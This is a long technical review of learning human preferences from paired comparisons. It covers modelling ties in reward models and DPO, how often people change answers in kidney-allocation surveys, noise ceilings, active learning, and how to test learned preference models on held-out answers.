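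They also propose a correction for data without recorded ties, which solves the formula backwards during training. They tested it on a set of more than 160,000 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. A very small language model ranked 53.3% of test pairs correctly without the correction and 60.4% with it, using θ = 5. The uncorrected figure is a weak baseline because it is barely above chance. The gain was smaller with a larger model. Excluding cases without a clear winner, an AI judge preferred the corrected model's responses 55.8% of the time and a second judge 53.7%.

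The correction probably does not work by undoing the effect of hidden ties. A θ of 5 implies that equally good responses tie two-thirds of the time, and that responses whose scores differ by 1 still tie 58% of the time. Yet when Liu and colleagues used two language models to check whether the responses in each pair were equally good, one labelled 847 pairs as ties and the other 3,553, about 0.5% and 2% of the data. The language models may have been too strict, but the gap is large. The correction also pushes the scores of preferred and rejected responses further apart, which could help for reasons unrelated to ties.

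Liu and colleagues then trained on the pairs that the language models had labelled as ties, mixed with ordinary pairs in varying proportions. The higher the share of ties, the more often the tie-aware version beat the standard one, and it won clearly when all the pairs were ties. Training normally starts from a model whose score differences are all zero, which already satisfies a tie-aware objective, so training on ties alone leaves the model unchanged. The all-ties comparison therefore shows that an unchanged model did better than one trained on arbitrary winners. This is a good reason not to train on arbitrary winners, but deleting the tied pairs would have had the same effect. Liu and colleagues name the lack of human-labelled ties as the main limitation of their work.

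### Ties in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It scores each response by the change in its log-probability since training began, multiplied by a constant β, and adjusts the language model so that the Bradley–Terry formula fits the picks.

Developers commonly discard near-ties before using direct preference optimization (DPO). Chen and colleagues cite two examples. Meta dropped pairs of similar responses for Llama 3, and Alibaba used a reward model to select the best and worst of several responses for Qwen2. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with Rao and Kupper's formula and with Davidson's, then tested whether tied pairs could be useful.

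In the main experiment, a language model translated many Chinese sentences into English, 32 times each. An automatic measure scored every translation by comparing it with a human translation. The best and worst translations of a sentence formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Standard DPO received the tied pairs with the slightly higher-scoring translation marked as the winner, while the tie-aware versions received them as ties.

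Adding tied pairs made standard DPO worse at nearly every distance from the original model. The tie-aware versions didn't get worse. They translated about as well as standard DPO trained only on clear pairs, and stayed closer to the original model. Chen and colleagues found the same in French-to-English translation and in summarization.

Their explanation for the second effect starts from the ideal result of DPO. If people prefer the first response to the second with probability γ, training should multiply the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by

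(γ / (1 − γ))^(1/β)

When γ is one half, this factor is 1, so a tied pair trains the model to leave the ratio unchanged. A false preference can greatly distort the ratio. With β = 0.1, a γ of only 0.6 multiplies it by 58, and a γ of 0.8 multiplies it by about a million.

Chen and colleagues also gave the trained models new translation pairs and used the Rao–Kupper formula to classify each as clear or tied. With β = 0.1, the results were:

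| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Standard deviation of score differences on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Standard DPO, tied pairs added | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version, tied pairs added | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The first row shows a drawback of dropping ties that doesn't appear in translation quality. A model trained only on clear preferences often assigns a strong preference, in one direction or the other, to two translations of almost equal quality, because nothing in its training taught it to treat any pair as close. This may not matter to a developer who only wants better translations, but it would matter to someone who wants to know which cases are close enough to send to a person.

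A later version by Chen and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, also reports improvements over standard DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning, so the case for tie-aware training is better supported than it was in 2024. But the ties in the translation and summarization experiments came from automatic scoring rather than from people. The translation ties were the pairs with the closest automatic scores, and the summarization ties were the pairs that an earlier DPO model scored most similarly. These ties resemble indifference much more than conflict. If annotators are torn because one response is more helpful and the other is safer, a tie-aware objective will still pull the two scores together, and the model will lose the information that each response had a serious advantage.

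### How often people declare ties between chatbots

Chatbot Arena provides a large record of ties from real people. Visitors to the website enter a prompt, see responses from two language models and vote for one of them or for a tie. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed the pairs of models with at least 200 definite votes. The median tie rate across these pairs was 11.4%. Among closely matched pairs, in which each model won between 40% and 60% of the definite votes, it was 21.1%.

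Ties therefore become more common as the contest gets closer, as both Rao–Kupper and Davidson predict. But the figures don't measure how often people call two equally good *responses* a tie. Two models can be equally good overall because one writes much better poems and the other much better code, and then most votes between them won't be ties. So 21.1% can't replace the 50% that Chen and colleagues assumed, although it gives some reason to estimate that number from data instead of fixing it in advance.

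Lee also asked how the treatment of ties affects the number of votes needed to tell which of two models is better. The relevant quantity is the margin, the distance between a model's share of the votes and 50%. One of the closer contests (at the 10th percentile of all margins) had a margin of 13.3 percentage points with ties dropped and 10.5 with half-votes. By Lee's calculation, the votes needed to detect a difference nine times out of ten rose from 186 to 300. (The main text of the paper gives a 10th-percentile margin of 8.2 points with ties dropped, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the comparison between treatments doesn't depend on them.)

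Most of that increase comes from the formula, which assumes that half-votes vary as much as yes-or-no votes. They vary less because they fall midway between yes and no. After correcting for this, dropping ties and splitting them require about the same number of visitors, because a tie in a close contest contains almost no information about which model is better.

Lee concludes that modelling ties can't make it easier to detect which of two chatbots is better. This is compatible with the gains that Flanigan and Si found, because they were learning the weights a person gives to different considerations, and Lee's comparison has no such weights to learn. A tie between two patients doesn't show which one the person would favour, but it helps to determine the weights because it indicates that the considerations on each side are roughly balanced.

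BigCodeArena, a similar site for computer code, lets visitors record two kinds of tie, "Tie" and "Both Bad". The two options separate people who find two programs equally good from those who would accept neither. The Min-U and Max-U models from the previous section depend on this distinction. Lee's analysis drops both kinds of answer.

### Asking how strong the preference is

A tie option separates preferences that are too weak to act on from stronger ones. Graded answers also show whether the person finds one option slightly better or much better. Agresti (1992) showed how to extend paired-comparison models to such answers. In the Rao–Kupper version, the researcher adds more thresholds, and the person reports a slight preference when the perceived difference passes the first threshold and a strong preference when it passes the next.

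These answers could correct the error described earlier, in which someone uses drinks only to break deadlocks but Bradley–Terry estimates a difference of 2.94 per drink. Suppose the person's other answers show that they say "much better" when the perceived difference exceeds 2. A true difference of 2.94 would then produce "much better" 72% of the time. If the person nearly always says "slightly better" instead, the estimate must be lower.

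Language-model developers already collect grades of this kind. As Chen and colleagues report, the Llama 3 developers kept only pairs in which annotators had called the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". This uses the grades as a filter and then ignores them. A developer can instead build them into the loss from the first section, by requiring a larger gap between the scores when the preference is stronger:

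loss = ln(1 + exp(−(r(preferred response) − r(other response) − m)))

Here m is a margin that grows with the grade. Liu and colleagues point out that their correction for hidden ties is a variant of this idea in which the margin comes from a formula, not from anything the annotator said.

A slider offers even more grades, but people use sliders differently. One participant may move it to the end for any clear preference, while another never goes past the middle. Treating the positions as a common scale would make the first participant's preferences look stronger. It is safer to compare each person's settings only with that person's other settings, or to estimate separate thresholds for each person.

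Response time requires no extra question. Psychologists often model a choice as a process in which evidence builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. If v is the average speed at which evidence accumulates and a is the amount the person requires before answering, then

(share of picks for A − share of picks for B) / average decision time = v / a

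Response times help most when the picks themselves are uninformative. Suppose a person always chooses the patient with more dependents and always chooses the one who drinks less. If the first decision takes two seconds on average and the second takes four, and the person is equally cautious in both, the formula implies that the first preference is twice as strong.

The recorded time also includes reading, distraction and moving the mouse. Some people are slow at everything, and most get faster as a survey goes on. A slow response can reflect conflict, as the model assumes, but an indifferent person may click something immediately, which a simple analysis would then count as a strong preference.

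Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) designed *ResponseRank* to cope with such noisy signals. It groups comparisons whose response times should be comparable, such as those answered by the same person. It assumes only that faster answers within a group tend to reflect stronger preferences, and doesn't convert seconds into utility. It then trains the reward model to produce larger score differences for the comparisons answered faster. Kaufmann and colleagues report that this needed less data than training on the picks alone and was robust to noise in the signal.

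However, their evidence for response times comes from simulated times. In the experiments with language models, they used agreement between annotators as the sign of a strong preference. Agreement is easier to collect than reliable response times, but people can agree almost perfectly on a weak preference.

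## How often people change their answers, and the limit this sets on prediction

A person asked twice to choose between the same two patients may pick a different one the second time. A model that uses only information about the patients will then get one of the two answers wrong, however good it is. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to ask the same people the same question more than once, which most preference surveys don't do.

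### Two studies that repeated the question

Boerstler and colleagues ran two online surveys about kidney allocation, with 30 recruits in the first and 82 in the second. Participants completed up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, and in the second survey they appeared twice per session, so a participant could see each one 20 times. The researchers expected nearly everyone to agree on three of the six and opinion to be divided on the other three. To make the repeats harder to recognise, they shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' sides. They analysed the people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first survey and 52 in the second.

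In the larger survey, average response stability (the share of presentations on which a person gives their more frequent answer) was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the uncontroversial comparisons and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the controversial ones. In the smaller survey, only one comparison really divided people, and average stability on it was 89.7%. Stability varied widely from person to person. On each controversial comparison in the larger survey, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while a few split theirs almost evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six comparisons.

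Asking people the same question repeatedly also helps to explain an even split. In one controversial comparison, 52.9% of all picks went to one patient and 47.1% to the other. The average and spread of people's stability imply that two answers differed about 20% of the time when they came from the same person and about 50% of the time when they came from different people. So most of the split came from lasting disagreement between people, not from individuals changing their answers. In the notation of Saravanan and colleagues, τ is about 0.6, on a scale from 0 (no lasting disagreement) to 1 (nobody ever changes their answer).

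*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with many more people. The researchers analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Patients now had eight features, including years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, so each person saw each one six to ten times. On average, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The rate could be higher in the general population, because people who stay in a long study may be more careful than those who drop out.

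In both studies, stability depended on how evenly the features were balanced, not on how many differed. Keswani and colleagues found the highest stability on two comparisons in which all eight features differed but most favoured the same patient. Stability was lower when only four features differed, two on each side. Boerstler and colleagues found 99% stability on a comparison with five differing features, the same number as in the three controversial comparisons.

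### The noise ceiling

Let p be the probability that a person picks A in a certain comparison. A model that predicts A will be right with probability p, and a model that predicts B will be right with probability 1 − p. Alternating between the two predictions gives an average of these figures, which can't beat the larger one. So

best possible accuracy = the larger of p and 1 − p

This is the noise ceiling for that comparison. Response stability estimates the same ceiling, so the figures from Boerstler and colleagues imply one of about 86% to 88% for their controversial comparisons.

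A different quantity is how often two of the person's own answers agree. Both are A with probability p × p and both are B with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), if the answers are independent. Therefore

self-agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The best possible log-likelihood per answer is p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p), which a model reaches by predicting the probability p itself. Some values:

| Probability of the more frequent answer | Best possible accuracy | Self-agreement | Best possible log-likelihood |
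|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 58% | −0.61 |
| 0.86 | 86% | 76% | −0.40 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | −0.06 |

Self-agreement is lower than the highest accuracy a model can reach, because both of the person's answers vary, while the best model always makes the same prediction for the same question. If a person gives their more common answer with probability p = 0.86, their self-agreement is about 76%, but a perfect model scores 86%. Treating self-agreement as the maximum would give that model a score of 86/76, or 113%.

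The person in the running example is close to this case. The model gives them an 83% chance of picking patient B, so if asked the same question twice, they would give different answers 28% of the time. Even a fitted model with exactly the right weights would mispredict 17% of their answers to that comparison.

Surveys with the same average self-agreement can have different ceilings on prediction accuracy. Suppose the average is 76%. If every comparison has p = 0.86, the ceiling is 86%. If the person is instead certain in 52% of the comparisons and chooses at random with equal odds in the other 48%, self-agreement is still 52% + 24% = 76%, but the ceiling is also 76%, because no model can predict the random choices better than chance. These are the highest and lowest ceilings possible with that average, and a researcher who shows each comparison only twice can't tell where between them the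 actual ceiling lies.

The ceiling also depends on which questions are repeated. Both studies chose their repeated comparisons deliberately, so neither 86% nor 99% is the ceiling for comparisons between patients drawn at random.

### Why a few repeats make people look stable

Response stability can't fall below 50%, since it counts whichever answer came up more often. Chance alone therefore pushes it up. If someone flips a fair coin ten times, the more frequent side comes up 6.2 times on average, so a person with no preference at all will appear 62% stable. The effect depends on the number of presentations and on the person's true probability of giving their preferred answer:

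| Times shown | Measured stability if the true figure is 50% | If it is 60% | If it is 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 76% | 88% |
| 6 | 66% | 67% | 86% |
| 10 | 62% | 65% | 86% |
| 20 | 59% | 62% | 86% |

With six or more presentations, the inflation is negligible for people who clearly lean one way, so it hardly affects the averages in the two studies. It matters for the people who waver most. For example, someone who chooses at random looks more stable after three sessions of the survey by Keswani and colleagues than after five.

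Measuring how often pairs of a person's answers to the same question agree avoids this problem. If a person picks A eight times out of ten, 29 of the 45 pairs of answers agree, or 64%. If they answered by flipping a fair coin, 50% of pairs would agree on average, no matter how few times the question was repeated.

### Slips and close calls

A changed answer may be a slip. To check, Boerstler and colleagues showed a window after each pick in the larger survey that identified the chosen patient and let people go back. People went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the controversial comparisons. Slips and lapses of attention should also affect easy questions, where people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. A random click would match the usual answer half the time, so random clicks probably made up no more than about 2% of answers.

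Haste doesn't explain the changes either. On the three controversial comparisons, people took an average of 11 to 14 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9 to 10 seconds when they gave it. Keswani and colleagues also found that people who took longer gave slightly less stable answers.

The evidence for close calls is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people should change their answers more often as two patients' utilities get closer, and both studies found this. In the larger survey by Boerstler and colleagues, the correlation between stability and the fitted difference in utility was 0.43 on the controversial comparisons. They first rescaled each person's weights to the same length. Without this step, the result would be partly circular, because inconsistent people get smaller weights and so smaller differences on every question. Keswani and colleagues guarded against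 another kind of circularity by fitting the weights only to comparisons they didn't repeat.

A person who finds a choice close may be indifferent between the options or torn between them. We also can't tell from the closeness alone whether they answer on a passing feeling or deliberately choose at random.

### Changing an answer on purpose

Economists have tested whether people vary their choices deliberately. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked 80 students to choose between lotteries for money and paid them for one randomly selected choice. In one part of the experiment, the same question came up three times without warning, with other questions in between. In another part, each question appeared three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance.

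During the announced repeats, when the same question returned within seconds, 71% of the students changed their answer at least once, compared with 90% during the hidden ones. Moods and lapses of attention should matter less over such a short interval. The students changed their answers almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. They spent a median of 7 seconds on the first presentation of a hard question and 2 seconds on each of the next two. Moving the mouse took about 2 seconds, so they probably weren't thinking the question through again. When the survey offered a coin flip for a small fee, 29% took it at least once.

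Agranov and Ortoleva then asked the students why they had switched answers during the announced repeats. Of those who had switched, 79% said they did so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify, and 12% said they had changed their mind. Only one person reported being indifferent.

The experiment itself may have caused some of this. Telling people that a question will appear three times could prompt them to vary their answers, and people can invent reasons afterwards. Agranov and Ortoleva also acknowledge that their data can't rule out a model in which a new random disturbance affects each answer, even when the same question is repeated consecutively. The usual derivation of Bradley–Terry assumes this kind of disturbance.

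They argue against indifference partly because the difference in expected utility between two lotteries did little to predict who switched. This is evidence against exact ties, but weaker evidence against close calls, because they estimated each student's attitude to risk from a single investment task. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the persistent switching and found more of it when salient attributes, such as the probabilities of the best and worst outcomes, favoured different lotteries. Task difficulty and mental load didn't explain the switching. Similarly, people in the kidney studies changed their answers most when strong considerations favoured each side.

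Someone choosing which patient gets a kidney has no winnings to hedge, unlike someone choosing between lotteries. The closest evidence on choices like this comes from a short follow-up in which 57 students chose how to divide money between themselves and two others. They could give everyone $13, or take $17 and give the others $27 and $1. Over three announced repeats, 42% gave different answers. A person might reasonably feel that alternating between the equal division and the larger total is fairer than always choosing one.

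Mental coin-flipping can't be the main reason people changed their answers in the kidney studies. Nobody announced the repeats, so participants couldn't plan to alternate. They could still flip a mental coin each time, which is plausible given how many people chose the coin in the experiment by McElfresh and colleagues. But after 20 presentations, nearly nine in ten people who always flip a fair coin would have a measured stability below 70%. In the larger survey by Boerstler and colleagues, only eight or nine people fell below that level on any controversial comparison. Most of those who changed their answers leaned towards one patient.

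### Learning and real changes of mind

People who have never thought about kidney allocation may work out their views as they answer. If so, their later answers would be more reliable than their early ones, and researchers should give the later ones more weight. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, people with above-average response stability gradually relied on fewer features and gave more weight to the most important one.

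This could be learning, but Keswani and colleagues point out that tired people also simplify. Participants' descriptions of their own reasoning at the end slightly favour tiredness as the explanation. The more stable people listed more features as important than their answers reflected, and they would have had less reason to list the extra features if they had decided those features didn't matter.

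Comparing answers within and between sessions helps distinguish a real change of mind from wavering. Suppose someone sees a comparison twice per session and picks A throughout the first five sessions and B throughout the next five. Their response stability is 50%, the lowest possible. Their two answers within a session always agree, but answers from different sessions agree only 44% of the time. For someone who flips a coin, both agreement rates are about 50%. Keswani and colleagues collected the data for this check, as did Boerstler and colleagues in their larger survey, but the stability figures in both papers combine repeats within sessions with repeats between them.

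The distinction also changes the noise ceiling. A model given only the patients can predict half of this person's answers, and adding the date lets it predict all of them.

Both papers looked for such changes by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions. Boerstler and colleagues found that models from two of the same person's sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models for two different people agreed on about 74%. As a benchmark, they simulated a person who always follows the same rules in the same order. Models fitted to the simulated sessions agreed only about 88% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely.

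Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. The benchmark is too strict to show this, because the simulated person always answers consistently. A fairer benchmark would simulate someone whose weights stay fixed but whose answers vary, as in the Bradley–Terry model, since that person would also produce different fitted models in different sessions.

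Keswani and colleagues corrected the agreement for chance. They fitted a logistic model to each session, compared the predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Stability is 1 when the models make identical predictions and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

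Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. It correlated much more strongly with response stability (0.65), as one would expect if inconsistent answers caused most of the difference between session models. Most of the instability therefore seems to be present from one day to the next, with a small drift over longer gaps. The study lasted about eight days for people who finished it, so it can't show how much moral views change over months or years.

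### How instability affects a fitted model

Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median of each measure, which left 147 people stable on both and 153 unstable on both. They then fitted a small neural network with a Bradley–Terry choice rule to 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group than in the stable one. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of 5 points, but it made more errors in every group.

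Part of the gap is unavoidable, because people who change their answers more often have a lower noise ceiling. The rest may come from training, since the same inconsistency makes their weights harder to learn.

To look for drift, Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In the unstable group, errors rose modestly with the number of questions since training for three of the four training sessions. Their regression for models trained on the first session implies an error rate of about 27% after 10 further questions and 31% after 240, assuming it uses natural logarithms. Most of the errors were present from the start, which again suggests that wavering contributed more to them than lasting change did.

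They also say that this group significantly changed the weight it gave to different features over time. The evidence for this is weak, because their measure adds up the squared changes between sessions and so can never go down. It would rise even for someone with fixed weights, because the estimates vary from session to session. The model stability score used to divide people into groups has a similar problem. As defined, it is a sum over consecutive sessions, so it partly measures attendance. Someone who attended five sessions has four terms, while someone who attended three has only two.

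Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why a person's answers changed, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. The reason affects what a developer should do. If the changes are noise, it makes sense to average all the answers. If the person has reconsidered, the older answers describe a view they no longer hold. If they varied their answers because a lottery seemed fair, a model that always picks their more frequent choice leaves out part of what they value.

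### Why active learning collects unstable answers

Active learning, which Flanigan and Si used to choose the questions in their simulations, tends to pick close comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, the information that one answer provides about a feature's weight is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (difference in that feature)²

For the same difference in the feature, a comparison with p = 0.5 provides 25 times as much information as one with p = 0.99. An answer that the model could already predict adds almost no information. But the comparisons that should be most informative are the close ones, and those are also where a person is most likely to answer differently next time.

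*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of choosing questions with picking them at random. The simpler method picks the question closest to the current decision boundary, where the model scores both patients equally. The Bayesian method tracks many plausible sets of weights and picks the question whose answer should best distinguish between them.

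The difference shows up in questions where the model predicts a 50% chance of picking A. For some of these, every plausible set of weights implies 50%, so the answer can't favour one set over another. For others, half of the sets imply 90% and the other half 10%, so either answer is strong evidence against half of them. The Bayesian method chooses the second kind, and so avoids questions that the model predicts the person will settle at random.

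Keswani and colleagues tested the methods on simulated people with linear utilities. When they added noise to the difference in utility, so that answers were least stable in close comparisons, the Bayesian method still learned faster than random questioning. The boundary method lost its advantage when the noise was large. So active learning can still help when answers are unstable near a tie, provided the noise is roughly the kind the method is designed for.

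Other kinds of instability hurt performance more. When the simulated people drew slightly different weights for every question, neither method did noticeably better than asking random questions at almost every noise level. The methods also did worse when a person's weights changed partway through. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method recovered quickly. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods did no better than asking random questions, and sometimes worse, because they kept choosing questions based on answers that no longer applied.

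These results come from simulated people with few features and at most 50 questions, so they identify risks but don't show how common they are. The simulations also leave out tie-breaking habits, such as always picking the person who drinks less. A method that keeps returning to close comparisons will record these habits more often than random questions would.

Because active learning favours close comparisons, the answers it collects also have a lower noise ceiling. If the person gives their more frequent answer about 65% of the time on those questions, no model can be expected to predict more than about 65% of the answers correctly. The same score might be poor on questions about randomly chosen patients.

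## Testing a learned model on held-out answers

A model can reproduce the answers used to fit it and still predict new ones badly. This happened with the neural network that McElfresh and colleagues fitted to each person in the coin group of Study 2. Researchers therefore leave some answers out of the fitting and test the model on those.

Suppose a person has answered 40 kidney comparisons. The researcher sets aside 20 answers at random, fits the weights to the other 20, and uses those weights to predict the answers set aside. The researcher then scores the predictions, compares the score with those of simpler methods on the same answers, and works out how much of the score could be due to luck.

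With only 40 answers, fitting the model to half of them wastes data. In cross-validation, the researcher instead divides the answers into, say, five groups of eight, holds out each group in turn and fits the model to the other 32, so that every answer is used once for testing. The five sets of weights differ slightly, so the average score measures the fitting method more than any one set of weights.

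The held-out answers stop being a fair test once the researcher uses them to choose between models. If eight models all make random predictions, the best of them will get about 66% of 20 answers right on average. Researchers avoid this by using a separate part of the fitting data to choose a model, then scoring only that model on the held-out answers.

### What to hold out

The choice of what to hold out determines what a good score is evidence for:

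| Held out | Example | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Half of each person's comparisons, chosen at random | The model predicts these people's answers to similar new comparisons |
| People | Some participants, whose answers play no part in training | The model works for people outside the study |
| Later sessions | Everything after the first week | The predictions stay good for at least as long as the gap |
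| Topics | Fit to kidney choices, test on who gets a hospital bed | The model captures values that carry over to another kind of decision |

McElfresh and colleagues distinguish two uses of a learned model that need different splits between training and test data. A hospital that relies on a small panel of experts might want to predict what they would say about future cases. The test set should then contain new answers from people whose earlier answers were used to train the model. If the hospital instead wants a model that represents a whole population, most of whom nobody has asked, it should test on answers from people who are not in the training data.

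The test of models fitted to pooled answers from 100 people combines new answers from those people with answers from people whose data wasn't used for fitting. In the forced group, it used 2,000 further answers from the same 100 people and 1,280 from the remaining 32, so about 61% of the score comes from people whose other answers were used to fit the model. Scoring the two sets of people separately would show how well the model predicts the answers of new people.

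When testing a model on new people, researchers must decide how much information about them to give it. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained their models on half of the people in each data set. For each person in the other half, they gave the model some of that person's ratings and had it predict the rest. This test supports the claim that a model can adapt to a new person from a few answers, an ability most applications need.

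Researchers can combine splits further. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a test on new people and new products at once, over two waves of a survey about prices. It therefore claims that its method transfers to new people and products within the pricing task, but not to other kinds of question.

A random split over several sessions hides changes of mind, because some late answers end up in the fitting data. To avoid this, Keswani and colleagues trained on one session and tested on later ones. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) does the same over longer periods, using what 6,276 members of a survey panel said before a cutoff in 2023 to predict what they said afterwards.

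Topics are the hardest to hold out, because researchers need the same people to answer very different questions. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans for nearly two and a half hours each. They gave a language model a person's answers about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and told it to answer new questions as that person would. Such a simulation is called a digital twin. The 88 held-out questions came from experiments on errors of judgement and from a study of what people would buy at various prices.

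### Copies on both sides of the split

A test is too easy if the fitting data contain its questions. In the survey by Keswani and colleagues, the same six comparisons make up 12 of the 60 questions in every session. If a researcher pooled a person's sessions and split the answers at random, about a fifth of the test answers would be to comparisons that also appear in the fitting data. A lookup table that repeats the person's most frequent earlier answer would come close to the noise ceiling on those questions, but it couldn't predict answers about any other pair of patients.

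Near-copies of a question cause the same trouble. Swapping the left and right patients doesn't make a new question, and neither does changing an age from 40 to 41. The researcher should keep all versions of a comparison on the same side of the split.

Near-duplicate questions are harder to spot in ordinary surveys. Someone who says religion is very important to them has almost answered a question about how often they pray. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed and surveyed 1,052 Americans and then simulated each of them with a language model. They removed test questions that overlapped in substance with other survey questions or with the interview. When the model predicted an answer on a personality test, they withheld all the person's answers about the same trait.

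A language model's training text may also include the test. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found signs of this when they tested the digital twins from *Twin-2K-500* on the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training text described the classic version.

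### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy is the share of held-out answers for which the model's most likely answer was the one the person gave. It is easy to understand, but a prediction given a probability of 51% counts the same as one given 99%.

The log-likelihood uses the predicted probabilities themselves, and researchers usually report its average per held-out answer. The Brier score is the mean of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigned to the answer the person gave, so lower is better. Some researchers add up the squared errors for every option, which doubles the score when there are two options. With either score, a model does best on average by predicting the true probabilities.

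Calibration describes whether the probabilities match the frequencies. A model is well calibrated if the patient it favours at 80% gets picked 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In this example, three models get 80% of a long series of comparisons right, but with different confidence:

| Model's predictions | Accuracy | Log-likelihood per answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
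| 50% for both patients every time | 50% | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 80% for one patient every time | 80% | −0.50 | 0.16 |
| 99% for one patient every time | 80% | −0.93 | 0.20 |
| 95% on half the comparisons and 65% on the rest, correct at those rates | 80% | −0.42 | 0.14 |

The model that always predicts 99% is badly calibrated, because it is wrong 20 times as often as its probabilities imply. If a hospital used it to decide easy cases and sent every case below 90% to a committee, the committee would receive no cases, even though the model gets one in five wrong. The model has a worse log-likelihood than one that gives each answer 50%, but a better Brier score, because the Brier score penalises extreme mistakes less.

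Calibration alone isn't enough, though. A model that gives 50% to everything can be perfectly calibrated if the favoured side varies at random. The models in the second and fourth rows are both well calibrated, but the fourth also separates easy comparisons from hard ones, which improves both of its scores.

Researchers can't check calibration for one person with 20 test answers, because only a handful of the predictions will fall near any given probability. They usually pool answers from many people, group the predictions into bands such as 70% to 80%, and compare each band with how often people made the predicted choice. Errors can cancel out in the pool, so a model may look well calibrated overall even if it is overconfident about people who waver and underconfident about people who never do.

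### What to compare the score with

Whether 80% accuracy is good depends on the questions. In the forced group of Study 1, 83.4% of the votes went to the majority patient. Predicting the majority patient for every participant would therefore have been right 83.4% of the time, without using any information about individual participants. (This figure is slightly inflated because each participant's vote helped decide which patient had the majority.) A personal model that scored 80% on those questions would have been less accurate than this simple method.

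The majority answer is only available when many people have answered the same question. In Study 2, each participant in a group saw a different random series of patients, so a test there needs a single model, fitted to everyone's answers, that predicts what a typical person would choose. If a personal model doesn't predict the person's held-out answers better than this population model does, the person's own answers have added nothing useful.

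For a clean comparison, the two models should differ only in whether they have personal information. The personal models that Keswani and colleagues compared with GPT-2 also differed from it in design and in the share of each person's answers used for training, so it is hard to say how much of their advantage came from fitting each person separately. Sorensen and colleagues trained the same language model twice, once with information about the person and once without, and compared the two on held-out answers:

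information gained = average log-likelihood with personal information − average log-likelihood without it

A useful upper reference point for a model's accuracy is how often the person gives the same answer when asked again. This self-agreement isn't a true ceiling, as the previous section explained, but many studies divide a model's accuracy by it. The result, called normalized accuracy, can make a poor model look good. Suppose people agree with themselves 85% of the time, a personal model scores 80% and the majority answer scores 75%. The personal model's normalized accuracy is 94%, but the majority answer's is 88% even though it uses no information about the person.

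The share of the gap that the model closes is more informative:

share of gap closed = (model's accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (self-agreement − baseline accuracy)

In the example it is (80 − 75) / (85 − 75), or 50%. The majority answer gets 0% on this scale.

### How sure to be

Suppose a model predicts 16 of a person's 20 held-out answers correctly. Its accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true accuracy in about 95% of such tests, runs from about 58% to 92%. This interval uses Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula for small samples. The result rules out guessing, but the model's true accuracy could still be 60% or 90%.

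The width shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many. To know an accuracy near 80% to within 5 percentage points, a researcher needs about

0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.05)² = 246 answers

Few people will answer enough test comparisons for researchers to measure a model's accuracy precisely. With one person's answers, researchers can usually still show that the model beats guessing.

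Comparing two models on the same answers is a little different. When both predict the same patient, they are both right or both wrong, so only the comparisons on which they disagree help to separate them. Lee gives a formula for the number of votes needed to detect a preference between two chatbots nine times out of ten, at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance between the true vote share and 50%. If one chatbot wins 56% of the votes, δ is 0.06 and the formula requires about 731 votes.

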